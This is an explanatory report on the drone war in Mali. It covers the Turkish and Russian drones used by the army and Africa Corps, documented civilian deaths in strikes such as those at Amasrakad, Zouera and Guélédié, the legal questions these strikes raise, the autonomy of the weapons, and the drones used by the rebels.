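# Mali's military government, armed drones and the UN votes on autonomous weapons

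## Who is fighting in Mali, and which drones does the army use?

Mali is a West African country whose military government has fought jihadists and Tuareg separatists with armed drones since late 2022. Most of the army's drones come from Turkey. Russian forces in Mali have brought their own, and the government's enemies now fly armed drones too. In December 2023, Mali was one of four states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but it voted for the follow-up resolution a year later.

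### The war and the forces in it

The war began in 2012 with a rebellion in the desert north, which Tuareg separatists call Azawad. Jihadist groups soon grew larger than the rebellion, and French troops and UN peacekeepers spent most of the next decade trying to contain them. Soldiers seized power in Bamako, the capital, in August 2020 and again in May 2021. Their leader, Assimi Goïta, still rules. His government fell out with France, whose last troops left in 2022, and then asked the UN mission to leave. The mission closed at the end of 2023.

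Russian fighters took their place. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, arrived at the end of 2021, according to The Sentry (2026), an American organisation that investigates the money behind wars. Wagner announced its withdrawal in June 2025 and handed most of its work to Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry. *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (Lewis, 2026), a Reuters story, puts the force's strength at about 2,500 men. Africa Corps does less of the fighting on the ground than Wagner did. Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, cites figures from ACLED, a monitor that counts attacks and deaths from media and local reports, showing that battles involving Russian fighters fell from 537 in 2024 to 402 in 2025.

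Mali also has regional allies. On 16 September 2023 it signed a charter with Burkina Faso and Niger, both also under military rule, to found the Alliance of Sahel States (AES). The alliance is a mutual-defence pact, which its members present as a declaration of sovereignty.

The government is fighting two main forces. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and the strongest jihadist group in Mali. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg-led separatist force that formed in late 2024 out of an earlier coalition, the CSP. The two groups were rivals but now have a tactical alliance. On 25 and 26 April 2026 they attacked together across the country, on a scale that Chatham House's *Mali attacks show security cannot be delivered by military means alone* (2026) called unprecedented. A branch of Islamic State fights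 the government separately.

### The Turkish drones

The Bayraktar TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar, is a propeller aircraft that a crew flies from the ground. It weighs 650 kilograms and, according to The North Africa Post's *Mali takes delivery of new batch of Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones*, can fly for more than 20 hours, reach an altitude of 27,000 feet and carry up to 120 kilograms. Mali's army, the Forces armées maliennes (FAMa), displayed its first two in December 2022 at the Sévaré air base in the centre of the country. At least two moved to Gao, in the north, in February 2023. One of those carried the serial number TZ-03D. In *Mali receives more TB2, L-39 aircraft*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Binnie inferred from this number that three had arrived.

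Mali received more drones at handover ceremonies on 16 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, but accounts of how many differ. In March, Janes saw three TB2s on the tarmac and an AFP correspondent saw four drones, while the air force chief, General Alou Boï Diarra, spoke of a dozen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mali gets new batch of drones from Türkiye*. In January, Janes counted five, AFP counted six, and The North Africa Post reported two dozen.

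Binnie (2024) found the serial number TZ-17D on an aircraft in an army photograph from the January ceremony and concluded that Mali had received at least 17 TB2s. This is the firmest estimate, but it assumes the army numbers its TB2s without gaps, and it does not show how many still fly. A table in Nadawa, in *West Africa*, lists only eight Malian drones of all kinds in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the photographs. The government did not disclose a price, as Panapress noted at the time in *Mali receives Turkish drones to boost security, fight terrorism*.

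More is public about the Akinci, Baykar's larger twin-engined drone, because The Sentry obtained the contract. The Sentry's *Who Is Responsible for Mali’s Air War?* (2026) reports that Mali agreed on 15 August 2024 to buy six for $210 million, which allAfrica's *Un rapport de The Sentry enquête sur le rôle de l'Africa Corps* (2026) converts to about €183 million. The contract was signed not by the defence ministry but by Colonel Modibo Koné, head of the state security agency, which answers directly to Goïta and had a total budget of roughly $30 million in 2024. The Sentry could find no public account of where the $210 million came from. The terms heavily favour Baykar, which may withdraw without liability if it fails to get an export licence for even one component, whereas Mali must pay even if there is a war, an embargo or a coup.

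State television showed the first Akincis in late November 2024. Overt Defense's *Mali Becomes Fourth African Operator Of Bayraktar Akıncı Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2024) identified at least two in the footage and reported that Mali had also bought kits that turn ordinary bombs into laser- or satellite-guided ones. The larger kit fits a 500-pound bomb, nearly twice what a TB2 can lift. The army received more Akincis at Sévaré on 30 July 2026, but its notice of the handover, in aBamako's *Sévaré* (2026), gives no number. It is unclear how many of the six Mali now has, and it has probably lost one.

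### The drone that Algeria shot down

On the night of 31 March 2025, Algerian forces shot down a Malian drone near Tinzaouaten, on the border between the two countries. Mali described it as a reconnaissance aircraft. Nadawa reports that Mali valued it at about €30 million, almost exactly a sixth of the Akinci contract, so the drone was very likely an Akinci rather than one of the smaller TB2s.

aBamako's *Quinze mois après la crise du drone, Alger rouvre son ciel* (2026) gives both governments' versions. Algeria stated that the drone had crossed 1.6 kilometres into its airspace and then come back on an "offensive trajectory", and that it held radar images of this intrusion and of two earlier ones, in August and December 2024. Mali answered that the wreck lay 9.5 kilometres south of the border, on Malian soil. The two figures measure different things, the depth of the alleged incursion and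 the place where the wreckage fell. Both could be accurate, and neither establishes where the drone was when Algeria fired.

Mali and Algeria closed their airspace to each other on 7 April 2025. Mali and its AES partners recalled their ambassadors from Algiers, and Mali left a joint military committee that Algeria hosted. In September Mali applied to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, and accused Algeria of "premeditated destruction" meant to hinder Mali's campaign against the rebels, as AP's *Mali files ICJ case against Algeria* (2025) reported. Blain explains in *Mali Files an Application with the ICJ Concerning a Dispute with Algeria* that the Court cannot act unless Algeria accepts its jurisdiction. Algeria announced on 19 September that it would refuse. Relations have since recovered, and in July 2026 both governments announced that they were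 reopening their airspace and reinstating their ambassadors, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report. Mali's application was still on the Court's list that month, without a ruling.

### How a TB2 strike works

Before a strike, the crew watches from a ground station, often for hours, using a camera turret under the aircraft that works in daylight and infrared. According to SenePlus' *Le Mali reçoit des drones de Turquie*, an air force speaker at the January 2024 ceremony described the sequence as surveillance, detection of suspicious targets, tracking and, where necessary, a strike of "surgical precision".

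The crew then has to decide what it is looking at. From several kilometres away, a pickup with fuel drums may belong to fighters or to a trader, and the crew judges by where the vehicle is, how it moves and any intelligence from other sources. Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, thinks the army's strikes fit a pattern of "guilt by location", in which people become targets because of where they are. He was speaking to Vandermeersch (2026) for *A Recurring Pattern*, an investigation by the magazine Jeune Afrique and Bellingcat, a group that verifies footage and satellite images.

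Malians fly the Turkish drones, and Turkish personnel help with training and support. However, people interviewed by The Sentry said that the decision to authorise a strike could go up to Russian commanders in Africa Corps.

Once the crew has permission, the operator puts the crosshairs on the target and switches on a laser in the camera turret. The aircraft then releases a small bomb called a MAM-L. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects laser light reflecting off the target, and its fins steer it towards that light. The operator must keep the beam on the target until the bomb lands, so a human aims the weapon throughout its fall and could in principle move the beam to empty ground if someone walked into view.

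The army broadcasts footage of many of its drone strikes. Footage of a July 2025 strike in Zouera, in the Timbuktu region, shows a person walking near a parked vehicle before a drone hits it. A structure beside the vehicle then catches fire and several people run. The army said the vehicle was a supply truck for terrorists, while Médecins Sans Frontières reported four dead, three of them girls.

Sometimes a drone only finds the target, and another weapon strikes it. The Sentry reports that a drone circled Hassi Sidi, a desert stopping place, for half an hour on the night of 18 May 2026 before a jet bombed the men sleeping there.

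### What drones give an army that holds little ground

Drones let the army reach places it cannot safely drive to. In July 2026 it held its base at Anefis, in the north, through a battle of several days. But according to ACLED's *Is the Malian military losing against JNIM?* (2026), neither the army nor Africa Corps controlled the surrounding terrain or the main roads. On 18 July JNIM and the FLA ambushed a joint convoy in the Gao region. The next day JNIM shot down an army helicopter and killed its crew, the second helicopter lost in two weeks. A TB2 can watch the same roads for most of a day, help artillery correct its aim or carry out strikes itself, and the army loses no aircrew if it crashes.

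The army and its Russian partners have therefore relied on air power. Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, calculated from ACLED's data that recorded air strikes of all kinds rose from just under seven a week in the year before the April 2026 offensive to nearly 16 a week after it. Lewis reports that Russian and Malian forces have since retaken some of the ground they lost, though it is hard to tell how much the strikes contributed.

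A drone cannot occupy a town, and General Diarra cautioned in January 2024 that the TB2s should not overshadow the soldiers' work on the ground. The TB2s also need ground crews and equipment, which the enemy can reach. In September 2025 the FLA damaged a TB2 control post near Tessalit with a small drone carrying an anti-tank warhead, according to Militarnyi's *Azawad Rebels Attacked Bayraktar Drone Control Center in Mali With FPV Drone* (2025). When Malian and Russian forces withdrew from the northern city of Kidal in April 2026, they left Baykar ground-control equipment behind, according to Binnie's *Mali rebels capture UAV ground station in Kidal* (2026).

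### The Russian drones of 2026

After the April offensive, Africa Corps turned to one-way attack drones, which carry a warhead into the target and blow up with it. Three kinds have appeared.

The largest are Shahed-type drones, long-range aircraft of Iranian design with a piston engine. Russia builds them as the Geran-2 and, in a related version, the Garpiya-A1. The first reports came in May 2026, mostly from Ukrainian outlets, which have an interest in Russian weapons but also much practice at identifying them. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Latest Version of Garpiya-A1 Kamikaze Drone in Mali* described wreckage near Sévaré. In Kyiv Post's *Russian Shahed Drone Downed in Mali, Marking First Potential Use in Africa*, a Ukrainian sanctions official said that rebels had shot one down on 18 May.

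Stronger evidence followed on 24 July, when Bellingcat and Jeune Afrique published an investigation of attacks on two northern villages, Inafarak on 12 July and Talahandak on 17 July. They used satellite images to work out where footage of the drones flying and hitting their targets was filmed. The exact variant could not be established, but experts thought Russian manufacture quite likely, according to the text carried in METIS's *UAV event in Inafarak area, Mali on Sun 12th July 2026* (2026).

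Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali’s long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026) reports that a Telegram channel linked to Africa Corps captioned footage of the strikes with a promise that the rebels would now see "Gerans all the time". This is close to an admission that Africa Corps launched the drones, though not an official one. An unverified entry in METIS's *UAV event in Mali on Tue 18th August 2026* (2026) attributes a later Shahed-type strike, on a health centre in Tinzaouaten, to the Malian army.

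The Lancet is smaller and comes from the Russian company ZALA. Conflict Insights Group identified at least ten strikes since April in which Africa Corps used one. Hessoun (2026) reports in *Mali : la Russie déploie des drones kamikazes Lancet contre les rebelles* that a ZALA surveillance drone accompanied the Lancet each time.

The smallest are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. ADF, a US military magazine on African security, reported that Africa Corps had begun attacking rebel positions with them, copying a method its enemies had already used against it. The magazine is not neutral, because the US competes with Russia for influence in the region. Military Africa's article also draws on ADF's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

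### Who or what makes the decision?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether a drone fits this definition depends on whether a person or a machine handles each step: navigating, selecting the target and deciding to strike. Its range, its price and the absence of a pilot on board don't affect the classification.

| Drone | Navigation | Choice of target | Decision to strike |
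|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 | Ground crew, with an autopilot for routine flight | Crew, watching through the camera | Crew, with approval from commanders |
| Akinci | As for the TB2 | Crew, through cameras and other sensors | Crew, with approval from commanders |
| Shahed-type, basic version | Autopilot, on a route that humans load before launch | Humans, who enter coordinates before launch | Whoever orders the launch |
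| FPV | Pilot, through the headset | Pilot | Pilot, up to the last moments of flight |

The TB2, the Akinci and the FPV drone are remotely piloted. Software may keep the aircraft level or hold the camera steady, but people pick out the truck or building and attack it.

The Shahed-type drone is harder to classify because it needs no human control after launch. The basic version flies to pre-programmed coordinates and explodes there, whatever is at that point. The wreckage from Sévaré fits this description, and it included an antenna that resists jamming of the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. A human chooses the place to strike, whereas an autonomous weapon would sense its surroundings and select a target from them. The drone does still attack without further human action, and it endangers bystanders because it cannot detect them. At about 180 kilometres an hour, it would take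 nearly three hours to reach a target 500 kilometres away, and people could enter a building there in that time.

The constant presence of a surveillance drone suggests that Lancet operators find the target before they launch the weapon. Under this definition, the Lancet would be autonomous if its software chose which vehicle to attack, but not if the software only tracked a vehicle that an operator had already chosen.

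No published evidence shows the Malian army or Africa Corps using an autonomous weapon. The evidence about the Turkish drones, whose crews and chain of approval The Sentry has described, is better than the evidence about the Russian ones, which investigators have studied mainly through wreckage and film. Footage of an explosion rarely shows what software a drone was running. The exact variant of the drones at Inafarak and Talahandak is also unknown, so we don't know what electronics they carried.

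## How many civilians have the army's drone strikes killed, and how is this known?

Drones flown by Mali's army and Africa Corps have killed more than 200 civilians since March 2024, according to published reports. The true number is probably much higher, because nobody has published a full count and many strikes happen where outsiders cannot check them. The army says its strikes are precise and kill terrorists.

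### What the totals cover

The most useful totals are ACLED's, which Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses, cited in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Mali Forces, Russian Backers Kill Scores of Civilians in Drone Strikes* (2026), the army and Africa Corps carried out 47 drone strikes that killed 94 civilians between April and August 2026, compared with 22 strikes that killed 44 in the same months of 2025. Both periods averaged two civilian deaths per strike, so deaths rose because there were more strikes.

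The 47 strikes are probably only those that harmed civilians, though Reuters doesn't specify. At the weekly rate that Conflict Insights Group found after the April offensive, there would have been close to 300 air strikes of all kinds by the end of August. If only 47 of them were drone strikes, drones would account for about one in six, which is hard to believe of an army that relies on them so heavily. We therefore can't use the average of two deaths per strike to work out how often a strike kills civilians.

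Attar (2026), in *Mali : HRW accuse l’armée de frapper des civils*, cites an ACLED figure of 89 civilians killed by air strikes of every kind in the same five months of 2026. This is lower than the other report's figure for drones alone, so either one report mislabelled its figure or the two used different versions of the data. The gap is small, and both reports show the deaths more than doubling. Attar adds that the army killed 268 civilians in all during those months, twice as many as JNIM did, so air strikes account for about a third of the army's total.

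The figure of more than 200 is the sum of ACLED's 138 deaths in the two periods and 74 deaths that others reported from strikes outside those periods. It leaves out a rebel count of 21 deaths at Tinzaouaten in 2024.

ACLED misses any strike that nobody reports. Vandermeersch describes the dozen or more strikes that Bellingcat located as a fraction of those in the north. Many others left no footage or happened in places too remote to check. Counts can also miss people who die later of their wounds. After a strike on the market at Inadiatafane in 2024, a resident told Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, that many injured people had fled into the bush because nomads distrust the state. Two of them reportedly died there, and Amnesty's total of eight does not include them.

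Counts of civilian deaths can also be too high. Relatives may describe a dead fighter as a civilian, and the separatists, who publish lists of victims, want the army to look bad. But the army carries out hundreds of air strikes and investigators look closely at only a few, so the counts probably leave out more civilian deaths than they wrongly include.

Investigators mostly work from a distance. For its October report, Human Rights Watch interviewed 30 people remotely, including 16 witnesses. It also studied 12 photographs of drone debris and worked out where two videos were filmed by matching features such as buildings and trees to satellite images.

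### Amasrakad, March 2024

At about one in the morning on 17 March 2024, a drone hit a parked Toyota Hilux in Amasrakad, a town 160 kilometres north-east of Gao where many families had taken refuge from fighting elsewhere. A survivor told Amnesty International that the vehicle belonged to the health centre and was used only for its work.

People ran from the surrounding houses. Many went to a flimsy shelter in a compound they thought was safer because it had no vehicles. A second strike hit the shelter, killing nine people at once, and two women died within the hour. One man, whom Amnesty calls Elghas, had slept through the first explosion. His son woke him and led him to the compound, and he reached the entrance as the second strike landed. His wife and six of his children died inside.

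Amnesty puts the death toll at 13 or more, including seven children aged two to 17. It describes 12 deaths individually, plus the death of an unborn child whose mother was injured.

The army said in its communiqué that the strikes had helped to neutralise "many terrorists and some of their vehicles". Seven survivors and witnesses contradicted this. The army's own footage, which state television broadcast, supports part of their account. According to Vandermeersch, it shows a strike on a parked pickup and then a second strike nearby, the sequence the survivors described. The footage can't establish who was in the shelter. The army has published no evidence that fighters were there, or that anyone had used the health centre's vehicle for them.

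### Zouera, July 2025

The strike on Zouera is easier to reconstruct because several kinds of evidence point to the same place and day. State television broadcast the army's footage of the strike on 8 July 2025. Vandermeersch matched this footage, and videos filmed on the ground afterwards, to a spot inside the town. A satellite image from 9 July shows a burn scar there that was absent the day before. One of the ground videos appears to show a person's remains inside a burnt structure beside a vehicle.

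The count of four dead comes from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Its staff also treated five wounded people at the local health centre that day, one in serious condition. MSF described the place as Zouera's market. MSF is a better source than most because it had medical staff in the town.

None of this evidence shows what the vehicle was carrying. The vehicle may have been taking supplies to fighters, as the army said. But the army's broadcast did not mention the people who died beside the vehicle, and the army gave no substantive reply when Bellingcat asked about the findings.

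### Guélédié, September 2026

JNIM has a base in Guélédié, a village in the Mopti region. On the morning of 16 September 2026, a group of men sat under a tree on the village's outskirts, where a trader sold access to Starlink satellite internet. Residents told Human Rights Watch that JNIM fighters often used the connection to support their operations.

A drone appeared at about nine. One witness described it as white, with long, thin, straight wings, and said it left and came back at least four times. The fighters sent a WhatsApp message warning people that the drone might strike the Starlink point, then moved away. Many civilians left too, but 14 stayed online. The drone dropped its munition at about ten, killing eight men aged 25 to 40 and injuring the other six.

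A health worker who arrived about an hour later found six men dead and seven injured, one of whom died at the scene. He then called the army's base commander in Ténenkou, the nearest town with a referral health centre. The commander refused to let him bring the wounded in and warned him not to help them, saying they were JNIM fighters and the drone "could not have targeted civilians". The injured eventually reached the health centre, where MSF reported that it treated four people with severe burns and that one died soon after arriving, the eighth death.

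The army announced the next day that it had spotted "terrorist elements concealed under vegetation" north-east of Guélédié, with satellite communication devices and war equipment. Human Rights Watch determined that a video of the aftermath was filmed about 600 metres north-east of the village centre. It shows three bodies, a burned tree, two motorcycles and a solar panel. The two accounts agree on the place, the tree and the satellite link, but disagree about who the men were.

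Witnesses said that more than 100 fighters were in the village that morning but that none was among the casualties. Human Rights Watch interviewed only three witnesses, and people living under JNIM may not feel free to speak. But their account explains why the drone's crew might have expected to find fighters at the spot, which makes it more believable than one in which JNIM had no connection to the place.

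### Other reported strikes

The evidence for the strikes in the table varies. The Tinzaouaten figure, reported in The Atlas News' *Malian Drone Strikes Continue to Target Civilians, Tuaregs Proving Elusive* (2024), comes from the rebels, who had beaten the army and Wagner near there a month before the strike.

| Date | Place and target | Civilian deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2024 | Tinzaouaten, on the Algerian border | 21, including 11 children (rebel count) | The Atlas News |
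| 21 October 2024 | Inadiatafane, a market | 8, including 6 children | Amnesty International |
| 13 November 2025 | Tangatta, a family's tent | 7, including 5 children | Human Rights Watch |
| 25 April 2026 | Guimbé, a riverbank | 12, aged 8 to 18 | Human Rights Watch |
| 17 May 2026 | Tené, a wedding | 10 | Human Rights Watch |
| 26 June 2026 | Near Tidermène, a vehicle going to market | 8, including 3 teenagers | Radio France Internationale |
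| 29 July 2026 | Talahandak, a health centre | None reported | Human Rights Watch |
| 19 August 2026 | Tombonkore, a cattle market | 6 | Human Rights Watch |
| 26 October 2026 | Near Lerneb, a nomad camp | 13, including 6 children | Radio France Internationale |

Three more strikes are less well documented. Amnesty International lists one at Douna on 23 March 2024 that killed 14 people, 11 of them children. The Atlas News reported seven dead at Zarho that September, and Human Rights Watch cites reports that two women and two toddlers died at Albouhera the day after the Tangatta strike.

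Tidermène is among the best-supported cases. Radio France Internationale identified all eight victims, who included a village chief and a health centre employee. Its sources, some of whom support the army, agreed that the victims were civilians. Africa Corps published footage of a drone strike the same morning, with a joke about a "doctor" treating "terrorists". It did not give a location, but several local people recognised the vehicle as the one from Tidermène.

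Radio France Internationale checked the Lerneb figure with local notables, the FLA and two human rights groups, Kal Akal and CD-DPA, but the two groups may not be independent of each other. RFI quoted Tilla Ag Zeini as CD-DPA's secretary-general, while an AP story published by ABC News, *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say* (2026), names Ag Zeini as secretary-general of Kal Akal. The army announced on 28 October that it had hit terrorists who had hidden their motorcycles away from where they gathered. Ag Zeini replied that the motorcycles belonged to a civilian family.

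It is uncertain who launched the weapon used at Talahandak. Human Rights Watch calls it a Malian military strike, but according to Attar, the debris matched a Shahed-type drone. Other evidence on those drones points mainly to Africa Corps.

The strikes at Guimbé, Tené, Tidermène and Tombonkore killed 36 civilians, more than a third of ACLED's total for April to August 2026. If ACLED recorded the same tolls for these strikes, the other 43 killed 58 people. These four well-documented strikes were much deadlier than most, and a strike that kills one or two people on a desert track may get little attention.

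### Did the strikes break the laws of war?

The laws of war bind every side in Mali, the armed groups included. Three of their rules apply most directly to a drone strike:

- **Distinction:** an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.
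- **Precaution:** an attacker must do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, which can mean waiting or calling the strike off.

All three depend on what the attacker knew, or should have known, at the time. A civilian's death does not by itself prove a violation, and a violation is a war crime only if someone committed it deliberately or recklessly.

The army has its strongest defence in the Guimbé case. The strike took place on the day of JNIM's national offensive, and witnesses told Human Rights Watch that a column of fighters was crossing the river in disorder when the munition hit. It killed several of the fighters, so there was a lawful target. It also killed boys who were bathing and others who were washing a motorbike. Whether the strike was proportionate depends on how many of these civilians the crew could see, and on how much the army gained by hitting the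 column there rather than further on.

A drone strike on a crowded market in neighbouring Niger killed 17 civilians and three fighters. Human Rights Watch's *Niger military drone strike kills 17 civilians* (2026) argued that using an explosive weapon there was indiscriminate even if several fighters were present. A military lawyer might answer that the fighters were still a lawful target and that the issue was proportionality, but the strike would be hard to defend on that ground too, given how many more civilians than fighters died.

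The attack on the market at Inadiatafane raises the question of whether the drone's crew took precautions to protect civilians. Witnesses told Amnesty International that a drone had been overhead since nine in the morning, except for about an hour. The first strike hit five motorbikes under a metal shed around midday. A second hit a trader's vehicle 15 minutes later, and a third destroyed another vehicle. Even if the crew missed the crowd at first, it had those 15 minutes to notice it. Amnesty wants the attack investigated as a war crime.

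Crews also watched for half an hour before the strike at Tombonkore, an hour at Guélédié and three hours at Tené, so they were not making split-second decisions. But watching for longer doesn't necessarily reveal who people are, particularly at night. Human Rights Watch heard that JNIM fighters were riding motorbikes towards Tené with their lights off while guests, some also on motorbikes, gathered for the wedding. The crew may have confused the two groups. If so, the legal question would be whether the crew had done enough to avoid that mistake.

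At Guélédié, a Starlink terminal that JNIM used for its operations could count as a military target. The army could then have lawfully destroyed it, but still had to take account of the 14 people around it, and the crew could have waited for them to leave. If the crew thought the men were fighters, the strike's legality depends on the grounds for that belief. The second strike at Amasrakad is harder to defend, because the compound had no vehicle in it and people had just run there for safety. Amnesty International says the attack may amount to a war crime.

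Attar points out that the precautions for a Shahed-type drone have to be taken before launch, since nobody can redirect it afterwards. A health centre is a fixed building and is protected unless someone uses it for military purposes. Whoever programmed the drone that struck Talahandak chose the health centre, chose something close to it or had bad coordinates, and the debris cannot show which.

### "Guilt by location" and the army's answer

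Guichaoua's phrase "guilt by location" fits many of these cases. The targets include motorbikes at a market, a truck beside a market stall, a tent in Tuareg country and men under a tree in a JNIM village. Fighters were active near each site, but witnesses in each case denied that the dead were fighters. JNIM governs much of rural central Mali, so farmers and herders there can't avoid using the same wells, roads and markets as its men. If being in such a place is enough to make someone a target, the rule of distinction gives these civilians very little protection.

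The best evidence for Guichaoua's view is the base commander's reported answer to the health worker at Guélédié. The commander had not seen the wounded but inferred that they were fighters because a drone had struck them. This is one man's account of one phone call, but it directly describes reasoning that we can only guess at in the other cases.

Faulty intelligence would produce much the same pattern, and so would deliberate attacks on civilians. Tilla Ag Zeini told Radio France Internationale that the strikes recur too often to be blunders and bear the marks of deliberate attacks. Repetition alone doesn't prove intent, because a careless method of choosing targets would also go wrong repeatedly. Telling these explanations apart would require the army's rules for identifying a target. Amnesty International asked for those rules in 2024, along with the number and location of strikes and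 the civilians and fighters killed in each, but the army has not published them.

In November 2026 the army was still reporting "precision strikes" on terrorist camps and supply depots, according to Alwihda Info's *Sécurisation du territoire : l'armée malienne multiplie les frappes ciblées* (2026). At Tombonkore, witnesses counted six dead traders and herders and saw no fighters, but the general staff claimed that about 20 terrorists had been killed in the area. The witnesses' complaint is about whom the army targets. Laser-guided bombs are accurate, so the army's may well land where it aims them, but that does not show that the people they hit were fighters. Guichaoua compared the footage on state television to daily episodes "of a national saga", in which civilian victims seldom appear.

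### Has anyone held an inquiry?

No official Malian inquiry into any of these strikes is publicly known. Human Rights Watch sent its findings to the defence minister in August 2026 and got no reply. Letters to the justice minister in June and to the Malian and Russian defence ministers in October also went unanswered. According to Attar, soldiers who shot five girls harvesting rice near Niono in July 2026 later apologised to the families, but no similar apology has followed a drone strike.

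An announced inquiry might not get far. In April 2022 a military tribunal in Mopti opened an inquiry into the killing of at least 500 people at Moura by soldiers and Russian fighters. Two years later Amnesty International found that it had made no substantive progress and that nobody had been punished. The Sentry found that Russian commanders could approve drone strikes, which would further complicate an inquiry into one.

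There is no known public answer from the Turkish government or from Baykar to the findings about these strikes either.

The International Criminal Court can still prosecute. Mali gave formal notice in June 2026 that it was leaving the court, but Attar notes that the withdrawal takes effect only in June 2027. Human Rights Watch has asked the African Union's Peace and Security Council to hold a session on protecting civilians in Mali, but the Union suspended Mali in 2021 and has little influence over its government.

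## How did the separatists and jihadists come to fight with drones?

### The battle of Tinzaouaten

In late July 2024 a convoy of Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters advanced on Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border, where the CSP had fighters. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported in *Africa File, August 2, 2024* (2024) that militants stopped the convoy south of the town on the first day and forced it to turn back. The next day the convoy retreated into an ambush, which caused most of the deaths.

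JNIM says that it carried out this ambush. Long War Journal's *Tuareg rebels, JNIM each claim victory over Russia’s Wagner Group in Mali* summarises its account, in which its men attacked separately as the Russians fled from CSP positions. The CSP disputes this. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that fighters linked to both groups almost certainly took part. If so, relations between the groups had changed quickly, because they were still killing each other near the Mauritanian border in April 2024, according to Wassim Nasr, a France24 journalist with sources in both. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at the US military academy, interviewed him after the offensive of April 2026.

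*Russian Wagner Mercenaries Reported Among Those Killed In Fighting In Mali* reports that the army first admitted to two dead and ten injured, and said it had killed about 20 rebels. On 29 July it acknowledged a "significant number" of losses. The Express Tribune's *Al Qaeda claims killing 50 Russian mercenaries, 10 Malian soldiers in Mali* reports that Wagner, which rarely comments, conceded heavy losses the same day and named its commander, Sergei Shevchenko, among the dead. Neither the army nor Wagner gave a full toll, and the totals from other sources vary widely. The highest appears in the BBC's *Ukraine denies supplying drones to Mali rebels*, which doesn't say who counted. One of the lowest comes from a source close to Wagner quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine says it provided intel key to ambush of Wagner fighters* (2024).

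| Who gave the figure | Wagner dead | Malian soldiers dead |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military bloggers | At least 20 | Not given |
| Source close to Wagner, in Novaya Gazeta Europe | About 25 | Not given |
| JNIM, for its own ambush | At least 50 | 10 |
| Unnamed, in BBC | At least 84 | 47 |
| The New York Times, November 2024 | At least 46 | At least 24 |

The New York Times figures, which CTC Sentinel cites, are the most reliable because they include only deaths the newspaper confirmed. They are a minimum, so the toll could be 84, but 25 is too low.

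The CSP also used an armed drone at Tinzaouaten. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) describes this as the first documented drone strike by Tuareg rebels. None of the death counts separates people killed by drones from people killed by gunfire, but accounts of the fighting attribute most of the deaths to the ambush, so there is no good reason to think that drones won the battle.

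### Did Ukraine help?

On 29 July, Andriy Yusov, the spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence, said on television that the rebels had received "necessary information — and not just information" for the operation. He refused to explain "not just information" and hinted at more to come. Mali broke off diplomatic relations with Ukraine in August, and Niger and Burkina Faso joined it in accusing Kyiv of supporting terrorism.

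In October 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the cooperation went much further. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv denies media reports about supplying drones to Mali rebels*, Le Monde said that Ukrainian intelligence had worked with the rebels since early 2024, that Ukrainian specialists had trained some of them in the Sahel and others in Ukraine, and that the rebels were flying Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's foreign ministry said on 14 October that it "strongly rejects" the claim that Ukraine supplied drones. It also denied giving the rebels information, which is hard to reconcile with what Yusov had said on television in July.

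The evidence for training is now good. According to the Kyiv Independent, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, the separatists' spokesman, at first admitted only to "links with the Ukrainians", which he said were like those his movement had with everyone else. A year later, in October 2025, he told AFP that some FLA members had learnt to fly FPV drones in Ukraine and had then taught others at home. The interview is in eNCA's *From Donbas to the desert*. Ramadane had little reason to invent this, because it supports his enemies' accusation that foreigners are behind the rebellion. His account also matches what Le Monde's sources said. It is less clear when the training began. Nina Wilén of the Egmont Institute, a Belgian foreign-policy think-tank, says it began as early as 2022, two years before the contacts that Le Monde described.

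The evidence that Ukraine supplied drones is much weaker. Mali's prime minister, Abdoulaye Maïga, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that Ukraine had become one of the main suppliers of "kamikaze drones" to terrorist groups. Both Ukraine and the FLA deny any such deliveries, and the rebels could have bought their drones commercially. In July 2025 the FLA released pictures of a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, a type that Ukraine had begun using in battle only the year before. *Rebels Use Ukrainian Drone Tactics to Fight Russians in Mali* (Denton, 2026) treats these drones as key evidence of Kyiv's lasting influence. The drones suggest that the rebels learnt from Ukraine's war, but they don't show who supplied them.

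It is also uncertain whether Ukraine is still involved. Goxho (2026), in a paper for the Egmont Institute, writes that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters, but the sources for this are press articles. Denton cites Egmont research from the same month, presumably Goxho's paper, so the two are probably not independent. Wilén told Denton that the link today is "very hard" to pin down and that the Ukrainians had toned things down after Tinzaouaten because they saw it could backfire. Ulf Laessing, who runs the Sahel programme of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation from Mali, thinks Ukraine wanted to impress its Western partners and misjudged opinion in the region, where governments regard the rebels as terrorists.

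Russia and Mali both accuse Ukraine of a part in the violence of April 2026. Denton reports no evidence that it has helped JNIM.

### How the two groups' drones developed

JNIM had armed a drone ten months before Tinzaouaten. In September 2023 one of its quadcopters, small commercial aircraft with four rotors, dropped two explosives on a Dogon militia's camp at Bandiagara, in central Mali, but killed nobody. A second attack, which JNIM is suspected of carrying out, killed ten members of another militia in April 2024. *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025), a paper for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, lists both attacks with their dates.

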